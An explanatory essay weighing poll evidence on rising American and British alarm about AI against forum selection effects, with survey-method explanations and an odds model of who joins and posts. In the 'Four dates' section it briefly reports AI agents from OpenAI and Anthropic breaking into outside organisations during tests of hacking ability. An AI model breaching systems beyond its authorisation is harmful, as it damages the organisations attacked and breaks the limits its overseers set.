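# Is public alarm about AI growing, or are online forums selected for the alarmed?

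## What the question asks and how alarm is measured

Alarm about artificial intelligence (AI) is strong worry about what the technology is doing to people or may one day do to them. Pollsters measure it in national surveys, many of them American. People who read about AI online also see alarm on forums, and many have the impression that it grows every month. Some observers conclude that the public is becoming more afraid. Others reply that forums attract people who were already afraid and then push their posts to the top of the page.

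### Two claims that can both be true

The growth claim is that a larger share of a population is alarmed about AI now than before. The gap claim is that alarm is more common among a forum's members, or in its messages, than in that population at the same date.

Public alarm can grow even if forum users are more alarmed than the public. Suppose 20% of the public was alarmed in 2022 and 35% in 2026, while on a certain forum the shares were 60% and 75%. Alarm among the public then grew by 15 points, and the share on the forum was 40 points higher in both years. Showing that the forum is unrepresentative therefore doesn't settle whether public alarm has changed, nor does growth in public alarm show that the forum is representative.

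The claims are connected in one respect, because the alarmed share on a forum equals the public's share plus the gap. When the forum's share rises, either the public's share has risen or the gap has widened (or both). In the example, the gap stayed at 40 points and the whole rise came from the public. Anyone who explains *growing* alarm online purely by a selection effect (a difference that arises from how a group's members or messages came to be in it) therefore needs evidence that selection got stronger over time. The exception is when the forum itself grows, since a forum that doubles in size has twice as many alarmed posts at an unchanged share.

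People defend four answers:

- Alarm is growing: Americans as a whole worry about AI more than they did five years ago, which is the conclusion of Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).
- Forums are selected for alarm: online discussion over-represents people who were already worried, and is a poor guide to everyone else.
- Both are true: the public has become more worried, and forums are more worried still.
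- Technology circles differ from the public for reasons of their own, either because people in them see AI's abilities first (and so worry more) or because they like AI more (and so worry less).

Several of these appear together in a short thread on LessWrong, a forum where the dangers of AI are a common topic. The thread, *Is this true?*, opens with a request for data on a remark by the investor Paul Graham that people who understand AI well worry about it more than people who understand it poorly. One commenter agrees, saying the AI researchers he knows are more willing to support a moratorium than his other acquaintances. Another has the opposite experience, with friends outside technology who readily grant that extinction is possible. A third suspects that the worried researchers are LessWrong's own readers. Someone also asks the first commenter where he knows each group from, which matters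 because a person who meets AI workers through LessWrong and everyone else through family is comparing two filtered groups, and the filters could produce the whole difference. Only one commenter gives survey figures, and describes them as very weak.

### Four things called alarm

People disagree partly because "alarm" covers at least four things, and pollsters measure each with a different kind of question. General worry is a negative overall view of AI, such as being more concerned than excited about it. Expectation of catastrophe is the belief that AI could destroy humanity, and a survey question about that belief is called an extinction question. Priority is how high a person ranks AI among the issues that matter to them. Action is what a person does in response, such as joining a protest, writing to a legislator or changing their vote.

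Take an invented respondent, Ruth, who drives a school bus and uses a chatbot to write letters to her landlord.

| Meaning of alarm | What a pollster asks | Ruth's answer | Alarmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General worry | Are you more excited or more concerned about AI in daily life? | Equally both | No |
| Expectation of catastrophe | How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction? | Somewhat likely | Yes |
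| Priority | Which two issues matter most to you? | Rent and health care | No |
| Action | Have you done anything about AI in the past year? | Spoke against a data centre at a county meeting | Yes |

Her answers are consistent. She thinks extinction is possible but can't see what she would do about it, and her rent is due on the first. Her one political act was going to the meeting, which she did because of her electricity bill, not because of her general view of AI or her fear of extinction. A pollster who asked only for her general view would class her as unalarmed, while one who asked only about extinction would count her among people who expect the end of the world.

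The combination in her second and third answers is common. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that a quarter of 3,008 registered voters polled thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not put AI among their top two issues. The title's "don't care" overstates the finding, since voters can care a good deal about an issue outside their top two.

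Holding an alarmed opinion is also different from acting on it. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) carries a photograph of a small group with signs outside New York's City Hall. One photograph can't measure a movement, but *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues work for campaign and policy organisations and favour a different message, so they have a stake in that conclusion.

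Even when polls use the same meaning of alarm, their wording can change the result substantially. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Two weeks later, an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll found that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Opinion surely did not change that much in two weeks. Quinnipiac's figure combines the "very concerned" (38%) with the "somewhat concerned" (35%), and the "very concerned" share alone is close to the ABC result. Being somewhat concerned about something that could *potentially* happen is a much weaker position than calling the risk high.

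### How a poll works

A poll estimates what many millions of people think from the answers of one or two thousand. Undark, a science magazine, repeats the usual comparison with soup, in which one ladle from a well-stirred pot is enough to show what is in it, however large the pot. The pollster's equivalent of stirring is to draw respondents at random from the population, so that nobody gets in by volunteering. This is called a probability sample. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, recruits by post. In one yearly round it mailed 13,500 randomly chosen addresses, heard back from about 4,000, and invited a quarter of those to join its standing panel, whose members answer surveys online.

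Pollsters who use an opt-in panel choose respondents from a pool of volunteers and weight their answers. YouGov polls this way, and its article on Americans' views of AI and jobs ends by inviting readers to join its panel and get paid for answering (YouGov, 2026). Such panels are cheap and quick, and their use has risen sharply since 2012, while polling by telephone alone has fallen steeply (Undark, 2024).

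The people who answer a poll never quite match the population, so pollsters correct for the difference by weighting the answers. If adults under 30 were 20% of the population but 10% of respondents, the pollster would count each of their answers twice. This works for traits that the pollster knows about and has population figures for, such as age or education, but it doesn't directly correct for other traits. If people who are fascinated or frightened by AI are more likely to finish a survey about it, they can still be overrepresented after the pollster weights by age.

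Douglas Rivers of YouGov objects that a good response rate to a randomised poll is now about 2%, so even a random sample includes only people who agreed to take part. He has a competing product to sell, but the objection is fair. Pew Research Center concedes in *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* that nobody knows the chance that a selected person will join. In the summer of 2021, Pew gave the same questionnaire to three probability panels and three opt-in samples, 29,937 adults in all, and compared the answers with 28 facts known from government data. The probability panels were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Pew owns one of the panels that did well, and the facts concerned things like voting and employment rather than opinions, so the results don't carry over directly to questions about AI.

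In that test, 8% of respondents in the opt-in samples answered "yes" to at least ten of sixteen yes/no questions, compared with 1% to 2% on the probability panels. Pew thinks most of them were bogus respondents clicking through for the reward. This matters particularly for the extinction question, because such respondents distort estimates of rare beliefs the most. If 5% of honest respondents hold some belief and 8% of the sample says yes to everything, the poll will show nearly 13%. But the probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, which suggests they include too many politically engaged people.

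How much such errors matter depends on the claim. If a panel overstates alarm by five points every year, the error cancels in a comparison between years but not in a comparison between the panel and a forum. So an opt-in panel with a constant bias may be good enough to test whether alarm is growing, yet still mislead about the gap between forums and the public.

A poll's margin of error covers only the error that comes from surveying a random sample instead of everyone. Kennedy and Atske (2026), in *How precise are polls really?*, call it "wiggle room", the range in which the true answer probably falls. For a simple random sample and a share near one half, the margin in percentage points is about 98 divided by the square root of the number of respondents. This uses the usual standard of 95% confidence, which means that if a pollster ran the same survey a hundred times, about 95 of the results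 would fall within the margin of the true answer. Weighting the responses widens the margin, multiplying it by the square root of the design effect. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports 1,330 respondents and a design effect of 1.68 for a survey on AI. The formula gives 2.7 points, and multiplying by the square root of 1.68, about 1.3, gives the published margin of 3.5 points.

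The difference between two polls has a wider margin of error than either poll alone, because both have sampling error. Pew's June 2026 survey had a margin of 1.8 points. Two independent surveys with that margin would have to differ by about 2.5 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, so a two-point rise from one year to the next could be due to chance. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* advises readers to look for a run of polls that move the same way, since two are rarely enough. The margin is larger for small groups. In a national sample of about a thousand adults, an occupation that employs one adult in a hundred would have about ten respondents, with a margin of around 30 points either way. National polls therefore provide almost no information about engineers who use AI, meaning working programmers who use AI coding tools.

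### Why only a repeated wording can show change

To measure change, a pollster needs a tracking question, asked in the same words at several dates, because small edits can move answers by as much as years of real change might. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports that in 2005, 51% of Americans favoured a law letting doctors provide dying patients with "the means to end their lives", but only 44% did when Pew asked about doctors who "assist" in suicide. Context can also change answers when the wording stays the same. In December 2008, 78% of respondents were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 88% of those who had just been asked about President Bush.

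The form of the question matters even more when polls measure which issues people consider most important. After the 2008 election, 58% of voters chose the economy as their main issue from a list of five, while 35% named it in response to an open-ended question. A pollster who adds AI to a list of issues can therefore expect the share of people choosing it to jump, even if public opinion hasn't changed.

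The best-known American tracking question on AI changed its wording after the first reading. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both, and Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) lists six readings since November 2021. According to a footnote, the written question in 2021 began by explaining AI as computer programs that learn human tasks such as recognising speech or pictures. Pew had dropped the explanation by December 2022. The concerned share hardly differed between those two readings (37% and 38%), so the change in wording probably does little harm to the long comparison, though a shift in opinion and an effect of the new wording could in principle have cancelled out.

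A re-interview panel questions the same people again, so a change cannot come from different people answering. Without one, a pollster sees only the net change. If 50% of the public is concerned in two successive years, it could mean that nobody changed their mind, or that a tenth of the public stopped being concerned while another tenth became concerned. Pew's panel only partly works this way. Many members stay for years, but others leave, new ones join, and Pew questions only some of them in each survey. Its published percentages compare the public as a whole at different dates and do not track individuals.

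Long series of either kind are scarce. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) finds that most surveys on AI are snapshots, and names two YouGov trackers as exceptions. One measures whether working adults fear the automation of their jobs, the other measures belief that robots will ever surpass human intelligence, and neither covers extinction. Academic surveys don't fill this gap. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers with public surveys on AI and found a median of 607 participants. Only 14 papers claimed a representative sample, and they used the term inconsistently.

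GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* describes AI as a shifting concept. Someone who answered Pew in 2021 may have pictured a voice assistant, while someone who answers the same question in 2026 may picture a chatbot, or software that works unsupervised for hours. A rise in concern on a tracking question therefore cannot by itself show that people have become more fearful of the same thing. The claim that alarm is growing could still be true, since people may well be more worried because there is more to worry about.

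### Four dates

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two weeks before the second of Pew's six readings. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Leading researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, and Pew's third reading followed two months later. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its own models had breached three organisations in similar tests. In September 2026 the leaders of both laboratories gave warnings about AI, with Dario Amodei of Anthropic calling on the industry to pace its progress and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreeing.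 By the end of the month President Trump, who has called warnings about AI a "hoax", had met technology executives at the White House over a pledge to police themselves. Pew took its latest reading from 22 to 28 June 2026, about two weeks before the break-in, so it could not capture any effect of the July incidents or the September warnings. Quinnipiac published its poll on 30 September and ABC's pollsters did their interviews from 9 to 13 October, when both the incidents and the warnings were recent news.

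## The case that alarm is growing across the public

The best argument that alarm is growing rests on repeated surveys of random samples. People can't choose to be in a random sample the way they choose to join a forum, so if worry rises across these surveys, the explanation can't be that worried people found each other online. If several pollsters find the same rise with different questions and different ways of reaching people, it is also hard to attribute the rise to one questionnaire. The data support most of this argument, though "growing" describes some periods much better than others.

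Alarm in this section means general worry, not an expectation of catastrophe or a high priority.

### Pew's six readings

The longest series is the question on excitement and concern from Pew Research Center (2026). Pew swaps the order of the first two answers for some respondents, so that neither gains from coming first. These are its results, in percentages of American adults:

| Date | More concerned than excited | Equally both | More excited than concerned |
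|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

The concerned share rose by 15 points in under five years, and the excited share halved. The latest reading comes from 3,488 people on Pew's randomly recruited panel. At that sample size, chance produces differences of about 2.5 points between two surveys, a sixth of the rise. Bias in who answers could still distort each reading, but it would have had to grow by something like 15 points to produce the trend. The AI questions were part of a larger survey, so people frightened of AI had no particular reason to take part.

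The timing of the increase weakens this case. Fourteen of the fifteen points came in the eight months between December 2022 and August 2023, and every reading since then has been between 50% and 52%. Americans are clearly more worried than they were in 2021. But if someone joined an AI forum in late 2023 and has seen the mood darken since, Pew's overall figure shows no matching rise in concern over that period.

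Most of the 2023 jump in concern corresponds to a net fall of 10 points in the "equally both" share, while the excited share fell by a net 5. ChatGPT was two weeks old at the time of the December 2022 survey. By the following summer, people had had time to try it, read about it and hear prominent researchers compare its successors to nuclear war. The timing fits the idea that chatbots turned a vague topic into a worrying one. But it can't show whether using them, reading about them or hearing the warnings raised concern, because all three happened within the same eight months.

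### Other pollsters and other questions

Gallup and Bentley University ask whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 40% chose "more harm" in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Gallup says attitudes improved for two years and then soured. Worry rose 8 points between 2025 and 2026 but was still about the same as in 2023, so whether it appears to be growing depends on which years are compared.

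The Quinnipiac University Poll recorded a steeper climb. The share of American adults who thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Quinnipiac's interviewers call random phone numbers, and the March poll reached 1,397 people, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the 2025 poll had a similar margin, the margin for the difference between the two independent polls is 4.7 points (the square root of the sum of the squared margins), less than half of the observed rise. The share expecting more good than harm fell by only 4 points, while the share with no opinion fell by 7, from 18% to 11%. On net, more of the rise came from people forming an opinion than from optimists changing theirs.

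Fox News polls registered voters drawn at random from a national voter file. In December 2025, 63% of the 1,001 voters polled said they were extremely or very worried about AI, 7 points more than two years before. Chance could explain a difference of about 4 points.

YouGov (2025) found that the share of American adult citizens who expected AI's effects on society to be negative rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025, 41% in April and 47% in June. The share then leveled off, at 49% in January 2026 (YouGov, *Acceptability of AI Uses*, 2026) and 46% at the start of April (YouGov, *AI*, 2026). Each poll had about 1,100 respondents, so the differences between the last three figures are within sampling error. The share who trusted AI little or not at all to provide accurate information followed a similar path, from 43% in March 2025 to 50% in June and 45% the next April. YouGov's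 respondents are volunteers, which may bias each figure, but a constant bias would not affect the trend.

Results from a different YouGov question could easily be confused with this series. In March 2026, YouGov (2026) offered answers running from "entirely positive" to "entirely negative", with "equally positive and negative" in the middle. The negative share was 47%, almost the same as on the usual question three weeks later, but the positive share was 16%, about half the usual question's 31%. Anyone who treated the two polls as one series would wrongly conclude that optimism had nearly doubled in three weeks.

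*Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, a survey report led by Rutgers University researchers, reports that the share of adults who say they are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Each wave had around 5,000 respondents, so an 11-point change is far too large to be due to chance, though these respondents, too, were not randomly selected. Confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed at 46% over the same period. If both results are right, AI lost few supporters in those two years, and much of the new anger probably came from people who already distrusted it.

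Reuters and Ipsos began asking about AI's impact on society only in March 2026. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 36% of adults thought the impact was negative in August and 39% did in September, the two latest polls.

| Pollster | Answer counted | Readings | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) | US adults |
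| Quinnipiac University Poll | More harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) | US adults, random dialling |
| Fox News | Extremely or very worried | About 56% (2023), 63% (December 2025) | Registered voters, random draw |
| YouGov | Effects on society negative | 34% (December 2024), 47% (June 2025), 49% (January 2026), 46% (April 2026) | Adult citizens, opt-in panel |
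| Rutgers | Angry about AI | 19% (late 2024), 30% (August 2026) | US adults, nonprobability sample |
| The Straits Times (Reuters/Ipsos) | Negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026), 39% (September 2026) | US adults, online |

### Two climbs, and why Pew recorded only one

Together, these series suggest that worry about AI rose twice. Pew recorded the first rise, between late 2022 and the summer of 2023. The second began around the start of 2025 and had ended by the spring of 2026, and YouGov, Quinnipiac and Gallup all recorded at least part of it. Between the two rises, worry was level in Pew's series and fell in Gallup's.

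Pew's figure moved by only 2 points between June 2025 and June 2026, which is within sampling error. The most likely reason is that its question sorts people into three groups by whether concern or excitement is stronger, and doesn't record how strong either feeling is. A man might have been more concerned than excited in 2023 because his bank's chatbot was useless, and then lost his job to a chatbot by 2026. He would give Pew the same answer both times, but he could move from "somewhat" to "extremely" worried in Fox's poll, which asks how worried people are. The results fit this explanation. In the two years to December 2025, Fox's top two categories grew by 7 points while Pew's concerned share did not grow, and Rutgers found more anger without any loss of overall confidence.

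Another possibility is that the questions measure different things. Gallup and Quinnipiac ask people to judge what AI does, whereas Pew asks how they feel about it, and people's judgements may have changed more than their feelings. Either way, the second rise looks real, because pollsters who reach people in quite different ways recorded it. It also seems to have involved fewer newly alarmed people than the first rise did.

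On jobs, Pew agrees with the other pollsters that alarm is growing. The share of adults who think AI will leave the United States with fewer jobs rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center. Gallup's equivalent rose from 73% to 79% in the year to 2026, and Quinnipiac's from 56% to 70% between April 2025 and March 2026. Pollsters disagree about whether more workers fear for their own jobs. YouGov found that 35% of American workers were concerned about losing their job or hours to AI in July 2023, and the figure has barely moved since, reaching 36% in April 2026. Quinnipiac found that the share of employed adults concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. Even in Quinnipiac's poll, far more people expected AI to reduce jobs overall than were concerned about their own.

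Unfamiliarity with AI can't be the only reason Americans worry about it, because more of them were using it during the second climb in worry. The share who had used AI tools to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% between Quinnipiac's two polls. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) put chatbot use at 49% of adults in February 2026, compared with 33% in 2024 on a slightly different question. Familiarity may still calm the individuals who use AI most.

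### Young adults are driving the recent rise

The clearest trend in these data is among Americans under 30, whose concern about AI has kept climbing. Among those aged 30 and over, concern rose mainly in the first two years of Pew's series. In June 2026, for the first time, a majority of under-30s (55%) were more concerned than excited, Pew Research Center reports. This trend is hard to see in national averages because under-30s are about a fifth of American adults. A 10-point rise among them adds just 2 points to the national figure, and a small fall among older adults can cancel it.

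In Gallup's polls, adults under 30 seem to have become more worried about AI since 2023, while older adults have become slightly less worried. Among those aged 18 to 29, the share who believed that AI does more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Among all adults, it was 40% in 2023 and 39% in 2026. If under-30s made up a fifth of the total in both years, the share among everyone older must have fallen from about 42% to 37%. This is a rough calculation that Gallup doesn't present, but any plausible proportion of under-30s would still show a fall among older adults.

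Young adults have gone from the least negative age group about AI to the most negative. In a February 2026 Pew survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that 48% of under-30s thought AI would have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over. Fox had found in December 2025 that extreme or strong worry about AI was up 13 points among voters under 30, nearly double the rise among all voters. In Gallup's surveys, the share of young adults with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41% in one year, while the share expecting AI to create jobs fell from 14% to 5%.

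There is strong evidence that some large part of the public is growing more alarmed. In 2023 alarm was growing among people of every age, but that is now doubtful.

### Partisanship

The rise is also uneven by party. In Fox's poll, it was 10 points among Democrats, 11 among independents and 13 among liberals, but only 7 overall, so concern can't have risen much among Republicans. In March 2026, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans told Quinnipiac they were very concerned about AI. In September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

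This gap may be quite new. In late 2024, Democrats had more confidence than Republicans in AI to act in the public interest, by 56% to 45%. Rutgers found that by August 2026 the parties had swapped places, with Republicans at 56% and Democrats at 44%. Donald Trump, who favours fast AI development, took office in between. A sceptic can fairly suggest that some Democrats who say they are worried about AI are worried about who is in charge of it. Gottfried and colleagues found a similar reversal on the government's ability to regulate AI, which Democrats now doubt more than Republicans do.

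Partisanship can't fully explain the growing alarm, because Republicans have become warier too. They are still the party most likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, but the share who do fell from 41% to 35% in a year, the largest drop of any political group in Gallup's survey. In Fox's polls, worry rose about as much among independents, who have no president to defend or oppose, as among Democrats.

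### The same people, asked twice

All of these series compare different samples of people. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead reports on a single probability sample of American adults who answered questions about AI twice, first between 17 February and 20 March 2026 and then between 16 June and 19 July. Of the 1,330 people in the first wave, 1,241 (93%) also took part in the second, so dropouts can't have affected the comparison much.

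The question closest to general worry was what impact AI would have on the United States over the next ten years. The results for that and for four other answers were:

| Answer | February–March | June–July | Change in full samples (points) | Change among the same 1,241 people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 | −1.4 (−5.1 to +2.3) |
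| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 | +3.4 (−0.3 to +7.1) |
| Government has done too much | 8.2% | 8.3% | +0.1 | −0.6 (−3.1 to +1.9) |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 | +12.5 (+9.0 to +16.1) |
| Support new data centres in their area | 21.3% | 14.4% | −6.9 | −7.1 (−10.1 to −4.0) |

General worry in Annenberg's panel did not change detectably between the two waves. The best estimate is a fall of 1.4 points, but the interval includes zero. Quinnipiac's figure rose by about a point a month between April 2025 and March 2026. At that pace, worry in the panel would have risen by about 4 points, which is above the interval's upper limit of 2.3. The questions differ, so the comparison is loose, but whatever drove opinion in 2025 had slowed or stopped by the summer of 2026.

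The survey was sensitive enough to detect a shift in opinion, since the same respondents swung 12.5 points against data centres in their area over the same four months. Americans evidently can turn against one part of the AI industry in a single season without changing their overall view of the technology. Somebody who follows the news of angry county meetings could easily mistake opposition to data centres for a change in that overall view.

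Annenberg also calculated the correlation between people's first and second answers, which would be 1 if everyone had kept the same position relative to the others, and 0 if the first answer were no guide to the second. For the expected impact on the United States it was 0.64, so plenty of people must have moved up or down the scale, even though their movements nearly cancelled out. Some will have changed their minds after bad experiences with a chatbot or after reading a good article. Others probably never had a firm view and picked a nearby answer each time, which is a reason not to read much into small movements in any of these polls.

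Among respondents under 30, the negative share fell from 53% to 47%, the opposite of what Pew and Gallup found over a full year. But each wave included only about 215 of them, so each figure has a margin of error of nearly 9 points. The panel therefore provides little evidence about young adults, and none about 2023 or 2025, when the climbs took place.

### After the warnings of September 2026

Annenberg's interviews ended in July. In September AI was constantly in the news, and 69% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that they had followed the calls from major AI companies for a slowdown. If warnings can increase general worry, they were especially likely to do so then.

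The Reuters/Ipsos figure rose from 36% in August to 39% in the poll that ended on 20 September, which The Straits Times describes as the highest since the question began in March. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If both polls were simple random samples of that size, the three-point rise is within the 95% margin of sampling error, which is about 3.8 points. The standard error of a share *p* is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/1,277, or 1.36 points at 39% and 1.34 points at 36%. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 1.9 points, and the margin is 1.96 times that.

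A rise of 3 points is within the margin of error. If opinion had not changed, two such polls would still differ by 3 points or more about one time in eight. With a design effect like Annenberg's, about 1.67, the margin would be close to 5 points. The August poll would have needed about 4,800 respondents to bring the margin down to 3 points, even before weighting. Because 36% and 39% are rounded, the unrounded gap could be anywhere between 2 and 4 points.

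"The highest since March" is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because when opinion is flat, the newest of five readings will be the highest one time in five by chance. Worry may still have risen in September, but this pair of polls can't show whether it did.

Quinnipiac's poll, released on 30 September, points slightly the other way. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53%, down from 55% in March, and the share expecting more good was unchanged at 34%. Quinnipiac called this "little changed". YouGov, however, concluded from a poll conducted from 18 to 21 September that concerns were rising quickly. The results may differ because the polls asked different questions. In a month of headlines about AI's risks, the news is more likely to affect answers about how serious those risks are than answers about AI in one's own daily life.

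Views on the pace of AI development give a rough check on whether alarm is growing. In February, 63% of adults told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. In a September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% said so, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The pollsters used different questionnaires, so the two results aren't a tracking series, but a large shift over those seven months would probably have shown up. Eight in ten adults in the September poll also thought the government should make it a priority to protect American workers and keep AI under human control, as Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

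The other polls show no surge in alarm, and the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of October 2026 can't establish one unless its sponsors repeat the question. In that poll, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, as The Pulse of NH reports, and 65% of under-30s called it bad. In February only 40% had told Pew that AI's impact on society would be negative, but another 31% expected it to be equally positive and negative, and 13% weren't sure. The two answers in the October poll add up to 99%, so hardly anyone took a middle position. If Pew had made its 44% choose, and 17 of those points had gone to "bad" and 26 to "good", the February result would also have been 57% to 42%. The whole difference could therefore come from the missing middle option, with no change of opinion.

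### Britain

British polling partly tests whether the rise is only American. *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (July 2024), from the technology think tank ITIF, reported on a survey of over 2,000 adults by the polling firm Public First and ITIF's Center for Data Innovation. More respondents than not thought AI would make things better for themselves, their careers, the economy and society, and their most common feeling about AI was curiosity.

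Two years later the tone was very different. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reported that in April 2026 seven in ten people in Britain were worried about AI's economic effects, half expected those effects to be worse than a normal recession, and one in five thought AI would cause civil unrest. In June a second survey involving the college found that only 29% felt positive about AI, compared with 51% for wind turbines and 63% for the National Health Service. In September, during a week of warnings about AI's risks, YouGov published an article titled *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

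Britons may have swung from hope to fear between the 2024 and 2026 surveys, but the two are hard to compare because they asked different questions for sponsors with different interests. On jobs, where the questions were most similar, Britons were about as gloomy in 2024 as in 2026. In 2024, 66% thought it likely that AI would increase unemployment, and in 2026 about six in ten thought it would eliminate more jobs than it creates.

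RAi UK (2026), a research programme on responsible AI, concludes from the British survey of 2,055 adults in June that people are becoming more cautious. King's College London quotes its co-author Kate Devlin as saying that anti-AI sentiment "seems to be on the rise". She is right to say "seems", because a single survey can't show whether people used to be less cautious. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) presents the April poll as the first wave of a new tracker, so a second wave with the same questions could show a British trend directly. For now, the evidence that worry is growing is much better for the United States than for Britain, and two rich English-speaking countries are a poor guide to the rest of the world.

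## The case that online discussion is selected for alarmed people

People who attribute online alarm to a selection effect can accept the polls. They argue that an AI forum would look very alarmed even if the public were fairly calm, because alarmed people's messages are more likely than other people's to reach readers.

Two hypothetical colleagues, Marion and Keith, read the same news story about AI agents breaking into a company. Marion is frightened and Keith isn't. She looks for a forum where people are discussing it and joins, while he goes back to work. If Keith does join, perhaps for help with spreadsheets, he reads more than he writes, whereas Marion posts most evenings. Her posts start arguments and collect votes, so the site puts them near the top, while his one question about pivot tables drops down the page. The next morning, a visitor to the front page sees posts by several people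 like Marion and none by people like Keith, even though the two colleagues were evenly split.

The reasoning works for any meaning of alarm, as long as it is used consistently. The best AI example is about the risk of extinction rather than general worry.

### The odds formula

The effect of the filters is easiest to calculate with odds. The odds of alarm are the number of alarmed people divided by the number of people who aren't alarmed, so if 20% of the public is alarmed, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Each filter multiplies the odds by a ratio:

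odds of alarm among displayed posts = odds in the population × joining ratio × posting ratio × ranking ratio

The joining ratio is an alarmed person's chance of joining the forum divided by anyone else's. The posting ratio is the average number of posts by an alarmed member divided by the average for other members. The ranking ratio is the chance that the site displays an alarmed post prominently divided by the chance for other posts. A filter with a ratio of 1 has no effect. The formula relies on the simplification that alarmed members write only alarmed posts and other members write no alarmed posts. In practice, an alarmed member may also post about unrelated things, such as a spreadsheet problem.

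Suppose the ratios are 5, 3 and 1.5. In a population of 10,000, for example, 10% of alarmed people and 2% of the others could join, alarmed members could write six posts each and other members two, and the front page could show 30% of the alarmed members' posts and 20% of the rest.

| Stage | Alarmed | Not alarmed | Alarmed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the population | 2,000 | 8,000 | 20% |
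| Members of the forum | 200 | 160 | 56% |
| Posts | 1,200 | 320 | 79% |
| Displayed posts | 360 | 64 | 85% |

The three ratios multiply to 22.5, which raises the odds from 0.25 to about 5.6, so an alarmed minority of 20% becomes a majority of 85% on the front page. This happens although nobody lied and no single filter was extreme. Joining has the largest effect, raising the alarmed share from 20% to 56% before anyone posts.

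A regular reader who sees posts from alarmed people fill even more of the front page cannot tell from the forum alone whether the population has become more alarmed or the filters have become stronger. If alarm in the population had risen from 20% to 30% and the filters had stayed the same, 91% of displayed posts would be from alarmed people. If alarm had stayed at 20% but the combined ratio had doubled to 45, the share would be 92%. Counting the posts more carefully wouldn't help, because an increase in the combined ratio to about 38.6 would produce the same share as the rise in public alarm. Separating the two explanations requires measuring alarm outside the forum, for example with a poll.

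Alarm on a heavily filtered forum also changes less than alarm among the public. In this example, a 10-point rise in public alarm raises the alarmed share of the front page by only 6 points, because few posts there were unalarmed to begin with. The gap between the forum and the public narrows from 65 points to 61, even though every filter is as strong as before.

### Who joins: the Harvard book event

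The clearest evidence on who joins these discussions comes from a lecture audience. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard University talk on 11 March 2026. The talk was about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so it was clearly not a neutral introduction to AI. Beforehand, 93% of the 89 people in the main analysis agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

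Other groups have answered nearly the same question. *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*, a press release from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed in an online YouGov survey in July 2023. The institute, which advocates regulating AI, commissioned the survey, and the press release paraphrases the statement slightly. Six weeks earlier, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had put the exact statement to 2,407 American adults from an online pool and estimated that 59% of the public agreed and 26% disagreed. *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) found that only about 40% of 273 undergraduates agreed.

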